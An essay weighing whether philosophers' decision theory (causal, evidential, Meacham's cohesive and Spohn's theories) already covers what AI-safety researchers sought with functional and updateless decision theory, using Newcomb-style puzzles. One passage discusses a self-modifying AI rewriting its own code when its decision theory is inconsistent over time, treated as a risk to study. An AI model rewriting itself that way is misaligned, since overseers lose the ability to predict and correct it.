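# Whether academic philosophy makes AI-safety research on decision theory redundant

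## The question, and the decision theories behind it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when she is unsure of their outcomes. Economists and statisticians also work on it, but one dispute within it is mostly among philosophers. It began in 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb in which two ordinary principles of rational choice lead to opposite answers. The literature is now so large that even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's long survey, *Causal Decision Theory*, covers only part of it.

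In the 2000s, a second group, worried about advanced artificial intelligence, took up the same puzzle. Many of its members worked outside philosophy departments. The *Timeline of decision theory* records that their discussion centred on the web forum LessWrong from 2009. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, paid for some of the work. Because the group's proposals came decades after the first academic ones, a funder or young researcher who cares about AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) has reason to ask whether philosophers have already made this research redundant.

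### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a reliable predictor predicted her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

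| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more in each column, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. One of the oldest principles in decision theory is that people should never choose a dominated act. Yet people who one-box nearly always leave with $1 million, and those who two-box with $1,000.

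Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an act is rational if learning that you did it would be the best news about results. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes, and let dollars stand for how much she values each outcome. The EDT agent then compares two sums:

- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, where p is the predictor's accuracy. The predictor has to be only slightly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

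Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act is rational if it can be expected to cause the best results. When the CDT agent chooses, the opaque box is already full or already empty. Her choice cannot change the contents, so she assigns the same probability, q, to the box being full whether she takes one box or two. One-boxing then has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

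One-boxers object that CDT agents end up poor. Causal theorists usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd case in which a predictor rewards irrational people. They can also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational once the boxes are on the table.

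Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of respondents leaned towards one-boxing and 39% towards two-boxing. Among the 48 respondents who specialise in decision theory, the split was 21% to 73%.

### The three formulas

EDT and CDT have the same skeleton, and so does a third theory that came out of AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, wrote all three in one notation while working at MIRI. In each, the agent takes every possible outcome of an act, multiplies its value by its probability if she performs the act, and adds up the results:

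EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

The theories differ in how they interpret the word "if". In the table below, E stands for an expected value, V for the value of the outcome, ACT for the agent's act, OBS for what she has observed, P for her probabilities, and G for a diagram of which things depend on which.

| Theory | Choose the act a that maximises | What the agent supposes | One-boxing against two-boxing, 99% predictor |
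|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(V ∣ OBS = x, ACT = a) | She learns that she did a | $990,000 against $11,000 |
| CDT | E(V ∣ do(ACT = a), OBS = x) | Her act changes to a, and only the effects of the act change with it | q × $1,000,000 against the same plus $1,000 |
| FDT | E(V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) | Her decision algorithm outputs a, wherever anyone runs it | $990,000 against $11,000 |

The "do" in the second and third rows is an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets one variable in her diagram of the world directly, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. In a CDT agent's diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her act to her payout but not to the box, so setting her act doesn't change the box's contents.

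Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm everywhere it runs. They compare this to two working calculators that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's display, but it would be silly to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still showed 7336. A good predictor of the agent is like the second calculator, because it has in effect already worked through her reasoning. When an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she also imagines her algorithm giving that answer in the predictor's model, which would leave the box empty. She therefore one-boxes, without believing that her choice affects the past.

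FDT and EDT agree on Newcomb's problem, but they disagree when an act is a sign of something that does not depend on the agent's reasoning. The traditional example is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while CDT and FDT agents smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, partly because defenders of EDT can reply that an agent who already knows her own desires learns nothing about the lesion from her act.

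They prefer a case in which that reply does not help. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known to be honest sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explaining that the letter is sent only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

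FDT has a large gap of its own. An algorithm that outputs "one-box" on a given input does so of mathematical necessity, so an FDT agent who asks what would follow if it output "two-box" is supposing something impossible, which philosophers call counterpossible supposition. The formula in the table works once someone supplies a diagram showing how a different output would affect everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for drawing such a diagram, and they described this lack as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

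### Parfit's hitchhiker and updateless choice

So far FDT has matched whichever older theory did better. It differs from both in a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell a lie from the truth 99% of the time. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

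If she reaches the city, paying will only make her $1,000 poorer. A CDT agent keeps the money because paying causes nothing good. An EDT agent keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had paid would be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there.

In the desert, before the driver has decided, an agent who will pay has a 99% chance of getting the ride at a cost of $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, for an expected loss of $10,990. An agent who will promise and then refuse has a 99% chance of dying, for an expected loss of $990,000. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she made any observations, so she pays. She knows she is in the city, but she does not use that knowledge to reconsider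 the policy. FDT agents also pay, because the driver's judgement depends on what their algorithm will output on arrival.

Whether this is a discovery about rationality or a mistake depends on the standpoint from which one judges an act. Someone who accepts the causal theorist's concession about dispositions can say that becoming a person who pays is rational, but paying is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares find that unacceptable because a CDT agent, given the chance, would rewrite herself to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. They do not want to call a theory correct if following it would lead an agent to replace it.

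They make the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem that has transparent boxes and the same structure as the hitchhiker's choice. They would leave the $1,000 behind even when they could see the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that the rational choice is to take both boxes, and he accepts that most of the people who choose rationally go home with less.

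The original proposal looked more like a software design than a theory of promises. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) opens with the instruction "Put yourself in the place of an AI". The AI has its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, that holds all its memories and sensory input, and it must pick an output. Dai reasons that if S returns one output on X instead of another, any program that calls S will run differently, and so will any program containing different code that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S, and the AI picks the output that makes the programs it cares about run best.

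Dai's first worked example was a bet called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. In Dai's version, she starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves her with $100 either way. The updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, when paying can gain her nothing.

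The 2009 version still chose one output at a time, for whatever input had arrived. In a follow-up post of February 2010 Dai moved the choice to the whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a way the world's history might go, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the agent's probability for that history if she implements f. The algorithm finds the best mapping before it reads any input. When input X arrives, it looks up the answer.

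UDT and FDT are closely related, and their supporters do not always agree on where one ends and the other begins. In Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between MIRI researchers and philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy, Rob Bensinger explained FDT as an umbrella term for approaches like UDT. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI separated three choices that the names combine: whether an agent identifies with her algorithm or her body, whether she reasons causally or evidentially, and whether she updates on what she sees. He thought the first was central to FDT and that most decision theorists had not really considered it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that philosophers had explored policies like that of the hitchhiker who pays before 2009, so how much of these theories was new is disputed.

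### Why people worried about AI took up the subject

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave MIRI's reasons at length. They asked what it means for a system more capable than its makers to decide well, and they thought testing alone could not answer this, because such a system would meet situations its programmers had never imagined. They compared the problem to computer chess. Long before a machine could play well, Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player as a search through a tree of moves, and people later used that description to explain what practical shortcuts were approximating.

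A deterministic computer program will take exactly one action, so ranking its other options requires saying what would happen if it did something it never does. For example, two identical programs might play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Standard causal reasoning has each program treat the other's move as fixed and defect. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was wrong, and asked what should count as a copy. The second program might be the same algorithm in another programming language, or it might match the first only 98% of the time. They credited philosophers from Pascal to David Lewis and James Joyce with extensive study of decision-making, but held that none had answered this particular question.

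Another worry is that an AI system able to change itself may have an incentive to rewrite its own code. This happens when its decision theory gives one answer before an event and another after it, as CDT and EDT do with counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* treats such rewriting as inherently risky and calls the issue critical to building safe AI.

These are arguments for understanding decision theory, and not all of them depend on anyone fully solving it. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai doubts that human researchers will soon solve it well enough to remove the need for AI systems that can find and repair flaws in their own decision theories, but he still values the research.

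### The redundancy argument

The case against paying for this work relies on two concepts from the literature on charitable giving. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem, relative to its importance. Counterfactual value is the difference a grant or career makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a university would have paid a philosopher to write the same paper in the same year, a grant for that paper has almost no counterfactual value, however good the paper is.

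Soares and Fallenstein applied a test of this sort themselves. They limited their agenda to "uncrowded" problems and left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software. They considered it crucial to safety, but a lively community was already at work on it. The redundancy argument turns the same test on decision theory:

1. Academic philosophers have worked on decision theory of this kind for more than fifty years.
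2. Their questions are the same as the ones that AI safety needs answered.
3. Their results are available to AI developers.
4. Therefore, further safety money for decision theory adds little.

Those who think the work was already done accept all three premises and the conclusion. Those who think the two groups ask different questions reject premise 2. They say philosophers mostly look for a criterion of rightness, a standard for which acts are rational however the agent reaches them, while AI researchers need a decision procedure, the process by which an agent actually chooses. Those who think the two groups need each other reject premise 3. They accept that the questions overlap a good deal, but argue that someone building an AI system can't use a result from a philosophy journal until people who know both fields have done further work on it.

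Premise 1 is almost certainly true, but it supports less than it seems to. After fifty years of work, specialists still split 73% to 21% on the founding example, so developers have no settled theory to install. That strengthens the case for more research only if safety money can buy progress that academic salaries have not. Even if premise 2 or premise 3 is false, it doesn't follow that the money is well spent, because a question can be new and neglected and still make no difference to how safe AI systems are.

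## The case that philosophers had already done the work

Those who think the work was already done can point to philosophers who, independently of safety researchers, reached something close to nearly every idea that sets UDT and FDT apart from CDT and EDT, in some cases decades earlier. By 2009, the philosopher Christopher Meacham had written down a rule that is hard to tell from UDT at first sight.

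### The puzzle and its first variants

Nozick's 1969 paper supplied the basic situation, in which someone else has already predicted an agent's choice. Nozick favored dominance, and therefore two-boxing. He asked readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no figure for its accuracy. Percentages came later. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), for example, uses 90%.

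Allan Gibbard and William Harper published one of the first full statements of CDT in 1978. They answered the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, which became the causal theorists' usual reply. They also described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the contents before she chooses. Meacham (2010) explains in *Binding and Its Consequences* how this version was meant to turn the taunt back on EDT. An EDT agent who can see into the boxes takes both, as a CDT agent does, so she ends up poor too. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same case almost forty years later to argue for a theory whose followers take one box.

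In Gibbard and Harper's other famous case, Death in Damascus, Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using a highly reliable prediction. A man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die tomorrow if the book names the city he is in. When he leans towards Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, so Damascus looks better. When he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better, so a CDT agent can't settle on either. Gibbard and Harper attributed the strangeness to the case, not to CDT. Reed Richter made the problem worse in 1986 by placing the man in the desert, an hour from each city, where he walks back and forth for four of the five hours before jackals come for anyone still outside.

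Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein later named a paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, after this case. An FDT agent expects the book to match whatever she decides, so she stops trying to avoid the city it names and goes to the one where she would rather spend her last day.

### Judging the chooser instead of the choice

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is mostly about bargaining, but its most relevant claim here is that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Acting on a rational disposition is then rational too, even when the act itself leaves her worse off. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) restates this as a rule about plans: if following a plan was the best option at some earlier time, the agent should carry out its later steps when the time comes.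 Parfit's hitchhiker therefore pays the driver. UDT agents also judge the act from an earlier standpoint, and FDT's defenders likewise compare ways of choosing by how well the agents who use them do. LessWrong readers noticed the similarity, and a post there, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, treats Gauthier and Yudkowsky as using the same method.

Gauthier did not say at which earlier time a plan must be best. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan before the prediction is to one-box, but afterward it is to two-box. He later retreated to a weaker rule, on which a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. The hitchhiker still pays, because without the commitment she would be dead. But a person whose threat has failed to deter no longer carries it out, so a good predictor can ignore her threats.

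Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" (1990) settles the question of timing by making an actual resolution. She decides on the best plan and later sticks to it because she resolved to, even if a fresh calculation would favour something else. Greene compares the resolution to dropping an anchor at a point in time. But she needs a warning, and in the usual Newcomb's problem nobody tells her about the prediction until she is standing in front of the boxes, so she has made no resolution and takes both. A UDT agent doesn't need the warning because she asks which policy would have looked best, whether or not she thought about it in advance.

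Philosophers also anticipated an objection to UDT. José Luis Bermúdez (2010) argued that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. The hitchhiker who is already safe in the city raises the same objection when she asks why the view from the desert should bind her. Sylvester Kollin, a doctoral student at Stockholm University, adds that "resoluteness" sometimes means an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a particular sensitivity to how a situation unfolds, and that an agent can have one without the other.

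### Meacham's cohesive theory beside UDT

Meacham's rule came out of a dispute about binding, or committing oneself irrevocably to a course of action. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described a trap called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth one unit to her, but she will lose ten units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her slightly better off. So she accepts them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. Arntzenius and his co-authors blamed Eve's inability to bind herself, not her decision theory.

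Meacham thinks this excuses the theory too easily. To tell Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself is only to tell her that she would be fine in some other situation. He also points out that other rules would save her without any binding, and he constructs one. An agent who follows it does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. She finds the "comprehensive strategy" CS with the highest "cohesive expected utility":

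CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. Each w is a way the world might be, iu(w) is the value she initially gave it, and ic(w : CS) is the probability she initially gave it on the supposition that she follows the strategy. UDT's revised rule, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), has the same form. The mapping f corresponds to the strategy, and M corresponds to the initial probabilities.

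Suppose that the agent faces transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

- Take one box whatever she sees: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Take both boxes whatever she sees: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She could also plan to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. Either prediction about her would then come true, and Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty in that case, so the plan is worth $1,000. The set-up excludes the reverse plan because nobody could predict it correctly.

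CDT and EDT agents don't use these figures because they choose after looking, when taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or $1,000 instead of nothing. A cohesive agent who reads the colon in the formula evidentially compares the strategies using the probabilities she had before she looked. She expects $990,000 from the strategy of taking one box and $11,000 from the strategy of taking both, so when she sees the million, she follows the better strategy and leaves the $1,000 behind. A UDT agent evaluates the mappings before reading her input, gets the same two figures, and makes the same choice. If the predictor has made a mistake and the box is empty, both agents still take only that box and get nothing.

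The theories differ in how they connect a policy to the state of the world. Meacham leaves this connection unspecified, so his theory has a causal version and an evidential one. Greene tests the theories on the original Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and wants a theory whose followers one-box and also smoke. The evidential version fails the second case, because a strategy of not smoking is evidence that the agent lacks the lesion. An agent who follows the causal version smokes, but may or may not one-box.

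Suppose the predictor made its prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. Committing to one-box before then helps to cause the million to be there, while committing afterwards only loses $1,000. The causal agent has to choose her strategy using "ur-priors", the probabilities she should have with no evidence at all, so she doesn't know the date. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing gains $979,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already been made, so she one-boxes only if her probability that it is still to come is above about 0.00102. Greene finds it hard to see how anyone could assign such a probability, and he objects that changing the date of the prediction could change her choice.

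| | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Does not smoke |
| Cohesive theory, evidential | One box | One box | Does not smoke |
| Cohesive theory, causal | Depends on r | Depends on r | Smokes |
| FDT | One box | One box | Smokes |

Greene suggests that FDT might solve the problem because an FDT agent asks what would follow if her decision function had a different output, and that question does not refer to a particular time. This is the safety researchers' clearest addition to Meacham's work, though it is also the least finished part of their theory.

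One smaller difference is that Meacham's strategies take the agent's current beliefs, values and options as input, while a UDT program takes raw data. Meacham's agent therefore uses what she has learned only to look up the act her strategy prescribes, never to choose a new strategy. He also sketched a "global" version in which one strategy covers every possible agent, so that different people can coordinate as one person's earlier and later selves do. This comes close to UDT's treatment of copies.

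Meacham's draft is dated 20 May 2009, and Dai posted UDT that August, which left little time for borrowing. But the two proposals had different purposes. Meacham needed a counterexample to the claim that every rule leads to disaster for people who can't bind themselves, and he discussed the theory's independent interest in a footnote. He listed one-boxing with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a success, among the counterintuitive consequences of the evidential version.

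### Fisher's dispositions and Spohn's common cause

Other philosophers had also considered when a disposition should be judged. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher repaired Gauthier's theory by judging dispositions from a fixed "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape them before the choice. In Newcomb's problem, that point comes before the agent meets the predictor, so she one-boxes. Fisher thought that appeals to intuition could not decide between his theory and CDT, and argued that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. Defenders of FDT share his distrust of intuitions about single acts, but his theory still needs a moment in the agent's history when someone or something could have shaped her.

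Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, took another route and claimed to stay within CDT. In the usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the prediction each have an arrow to her payout. Spohn added her decision, understood as the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention, as a common cause of the act and the prediction. In his diagram, deciding to one-box makes it likely, by ordinary causation, that the million is there.

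Spohn thought the idea worked even better for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A scientist will pay a person $10,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin at noon the next day. The person doesn't have to drink it, and a brain scan settles the reward before noon. Most writers conclude that a rational person can't form the intention. On Spohn's account, she decides to drink before midnight, and that decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. He also holds that a person with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer should smoke, and FDT gives the same result.

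FDT's diagram has the same shape as Spohn's, with one variable that influences both the act and the prediction. Spohn presented a first version of his paper in April 2003, years before UDT or FDT, so the similarity is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the redundancy view. But his variable is a mental state at a particular time. For it to influence the prediction, the agent must already have decided when the predictor looks, so Spohn has to say that she was committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it. He concedes that this sounds strange, and compares it to a settled belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which a person can hold without ever considering it. In FDT the variable is a mathematical function, so the agent one-boxes even if the prediction came before she existed. Spohn's account therefore covers fewer cases, though unlike FDT it avoids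 counterpossible supposition.

### Success-first decision theory

Greene calls a decision theory "success-first" if people propose it because those who follow it do well, instead of deriving it from axioms or from a view about expected utility. He says Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham proposed theories of this kind, and he describes FDT as a new form of the same approach.

Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist who varies a treatment and records what happens to the patients. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could vary either the act or the decision theory that people follow. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the theory, starting before the prediction, people with a one-boxing theory tend to get the million. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers are each right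 about a different experiment, and Greene thinks arguing about how to define expected utility distracts from that.

A fair experiment in idealised decision theory must meet at least three conditions. The agents' beliefs match the real chances, they have unlimited time and ability to calculate, and an agent's theory affects her rewards only through her choices. The last condition rules out a demon who kills followers of CDT whatever they choose. Greene also sets aside cases in which the prediction was made before the agent was born. He thinks such cases would test whatever produced the agent rather than her rationality, but FDT's supporters want their theory to succeed in them too.

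Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that one-boxers do better overall. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he groups together Fisher's theory, Meacham's and FDT, whose followers choose acts by asking what successful agents are disposed to do. He then describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if she finds that the agent would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but those who would one-box in the original get $1,000, while those who would two-box get $1,001,000. Greene's third condition doesn't exclude this demon, because she looks at the agent's choice, not the agent's theory. One of Schwarz's readers replied that people often reward someone they expect to be trustworthy, while demons of this kind are rare. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on which predictors an agent is likely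 to meet.

Philosophers have not widely adopted the approach. Greene's paper appeared in a volume on Newcomb's problem. A review of that volume, *Newcomb's Problem*, reports that most contributors defended the orthodox view that rationality applies first to choices. Greene and Chrisoula Andreou were among the exceptions.

### Whether the resemblance is enough

By 2012 philosophers had published versions of most of what makes UDT and FDT distinctive. Brian Skyrms had even asked, in 1982, whether a decision theory would recommend itself, and Meacham showed that both EDT and CDT can fail to do so. An EDT agent who expects transparent boxes would rather be someone who always takes only one, and a CDT agent who expects Satan's Apple would rather be someone who stops eating. Soares and Fallenstein raise a version of the same question when they worry about AI systems that would rewrite themselves.

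The wording is sometimes close as well. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act". Meacham's theory "prescribes the acts that the agent would have bound herself to". Schwarz's complaint that the FDT paper ignored this literature has some merit. Those who consider the AI-safety research redundant can also cite early work on programs that read each other and on uncertainty about mathematics.

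However, similar recommendations are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. EDT, Spohn's CDT, the evidential cohesive theory and FDT all recommend taking one box in the original Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons, and their recommendations differ in other cases. A developer who needed to know how an AI system would behave in a new situation therefore could not treat the theories as interchangeable.

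Philosophers had started the work that safety researchers took up, but they had not completed a theory. Meacham did not settle whose initial probabilities an agent should use. Spohn's treatment of the two puzzles needs only one decision in each, and he wrote that he did not know the right decision rule for longer sequences and thought nobody did. Safety researchers would still have saved time by reading the philosophers.

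In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 35 of the 48 specialists in decision theory favoured two-boxing, rejecting the answer that Spohn defended and that Fisher's theory also gives. So even if philosophers had already done the work, they had not persuaded most specialists in the field.

A funder could take this as a reason to pay for more work or as a sign that more work won't help. Spohn's remark that the topic "seems fought out" supports the second view, but he had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 until a new argument of his own changed his mind. If Greene is right that the two sides are running different experiments, more argument about the original problem probably won't produce agreement, because each side can accept the other's results. More work might still help with questions that philosophers have hardly discussed, which the survey did not ask about.

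### Dai's list of new puzzles

Wei Dai has since described the achievement in modest terms. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this research as a source of new problems rather than FDT as a clear advance. Dai is unsure whether UDT is on the right track, and lists seven problems that few people had been thinking about, though some of them are older than that suggests.

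1. Indexical values are preferences that mention oneself, such as wanting $100 for oneself and not for an exact copy. Someone about to be copied may want her two successors to share, but afterwards each will want the money. UDT leaves such values out. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses at length how aims that differ between people can defeat themselves, so the general problem is old, though its application to copied agents is less so.

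2. In a commitment race, two agents each gain by being first to commit to a demand, and both may commit too hastily. Thomas Schelling analysed contests of this sort in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Dai's version takes place in "logical time", where an agent gets in first by committing before she has worked out what the other will do. A possible remedy is to be updateless about logic, which means refusing to let even the results of one's own reasoning change one's policy. This part looks new. Comments on the LessWrong post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* refer to a 2023 draft by Martín Soto on why it may be impossible.

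3. Anthropic reasoning concerns what to believe when the number of observers like oneself depends on the answer. Philosophers have argued about it at least since Adam Elga's paper on the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2000. Under UDT, rival answers turn out to be different preferences, and Dai asks where those preferences would come from.

4. A few CDT agents live among many UDT agents, nobody can tell them apart, and random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while her partner gets 0. If 10% of the population follows CDT and the UDT agents cooperate, CDT agents average 4.6 and UDT agents 2.7. Gauthier had already faced this. He argued that people disposed to cooperate do better only if they can tell, reasonably often, whom they are dealing with.

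5. Game theory becomes more confusing when players' choices depend on each other mathematically, because a player can no longer hold the others' strategies fixed while she considers her own. Spohn published a paper on "dependency equilibria" in 2003, so philosophers had made a start.

6. UDT assumes that an agent can read her own source code and work out which other agents' choices match hers. People can't do this, and Dai asks how they should reason about such matches. Philosophers have discussed what a person's choice tells her about someone similar since at least 1979, when David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. They did so without any source code to consult.

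7. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what would follow if an algorithm had a different output, which is the gap in FDT. Philosophers have written about counterpossible supposition, but mostly for other purposes than choosing an act.

The second and seventh puzzles have the strongest claims to novelty. Both arise because the agent is a program whose behaviour is a mathematical fact that she may not have worked out yet. Gauthier, McClennen, Fisher and Spohn wrote about a person who forms a disposition or makes a decision at some point in her life, and their theories offer little help with such a fact.

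## The case that AI researchers are asking a different question

Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn wanted to know when a person's choice is rational. Someone who builds an AI system has to decide how the system will choose. Those who think these are different questions believe that even a correct answer to the first would not settle the second. If they are right, premise 2 of the redundancy argument is false.

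### Standards for acts and ways of choosing

The argument borrows moral philosophy's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A utilitarian's criterion is that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. She may still advise people not to calculate how much happiness each act would produce, because doing so is slow and others react badly to people who reason that way. This advice is about their decision procedure, and it is consistent with her criterion because people who follow it produce more happiness. Philosophers call a criterion "self-effacing" if it recommends that people make choices without applying it, and they usually treat this as only a weak reason to reject it.

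CDT can be self-effacing too. Suppose a developer who accepts CDT as her criterion has to install a program in a machine that will face Newcomb's problem, and a reliable predictor will examine the program before filling the boxes. Installing a one-boxing program causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and put in the million, so by her criterion she should install one. By the same criterion, the program will act irrationally every time it leaves the $1,000 behind.

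Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used R_CDT for the criterion of rational action and P_CDT for the decision procedure. An agent that runs P_CDT takes only actions that are rational according to R_CDT. Garfinkel thought that philosophers who discuss CDT mostly mean R_CDT, while people in AI safety mostly mean P_CDT. A philosopher can therefore defend R_CDT without recommending that anyone build an agent that runs P_CDT.

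### The 2019 exchange

Garfinkel introduced these labels in November 2019 in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, where Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, was taking questions. Shlegeris had read criticisms of FDT by Schwarz and by the philosopher William MacAskill and found them unpersuasive, though this meant disagreeing with the most obvious experts. He suspected that they were not trying to answer MIRI's question, which he described as how to write down a decision theory that would have good outcomes if he created an intelligent agent that used it. He wanted to know whether sceptics of updateless theories agreed that nobody should build a CDT agent.

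Garfinkel was fairly sympathetic to CDT but did not think anyone should build AI systems that consistently act on it. He knew at least a few other people who favoured CDT and believed none of them would recommend building such systems either, though he warned that this was a small sample. He concluded that the safety community had no pressing need to engage with academic decision theory. This is nearly the opposite of the redundancy view, because it makes the philosophers' work irrelevant to AI safety rather than a substitute for safety research.

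Garfinkel also thought that safety researchers had themselves blurred the distinction between criteria and procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality", which sounds like a criterion, but one section heading refers to a comparison of three "decision algorithms". Garfinkel found it understandable that philosophers read FDT as a criterion and criticised it as one. MacAskill had already complained that if FDT is a procedure, it is odd to compare it with CDT and EDT as if they were rivals.

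### Which dispute is about the question

Shlegeris had taken some of his view from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the subject in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Christiano objected to lining up CDT, EDT and UDT as if each were a step further from orthodoxy. He preferred to classify decision theories on two separate axes, according to whether an agent reasons causally or evidentially and whether she updates on what she observes or sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand. He classified Yudkowsky's view as causal and updateless.

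Christiano saw disagreement over causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) within both communities. Most philosophers favour CDT, but reasonable ones defend EDT, and people worried about AI are also divided. He thought the dispute over updatelessness was largely semantic, because philosophers and AI researchers have different projects and use words like "right" differently. He expected nearly everyone to choose something updateless when asked specifically how to make an AI. Even a causal theorist would agree that she should stop doing "the right thing" if she could.

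So the different-question argument covers only half of the subject. EDT differs from CDT and FDT on the termite letter, for example, because they differ on what an agent should suppose when she considers paying, and someone designing an AI system faces the same disagreement. Premise 2 still holds for that disagreement, although philosophers haven't resolved it.

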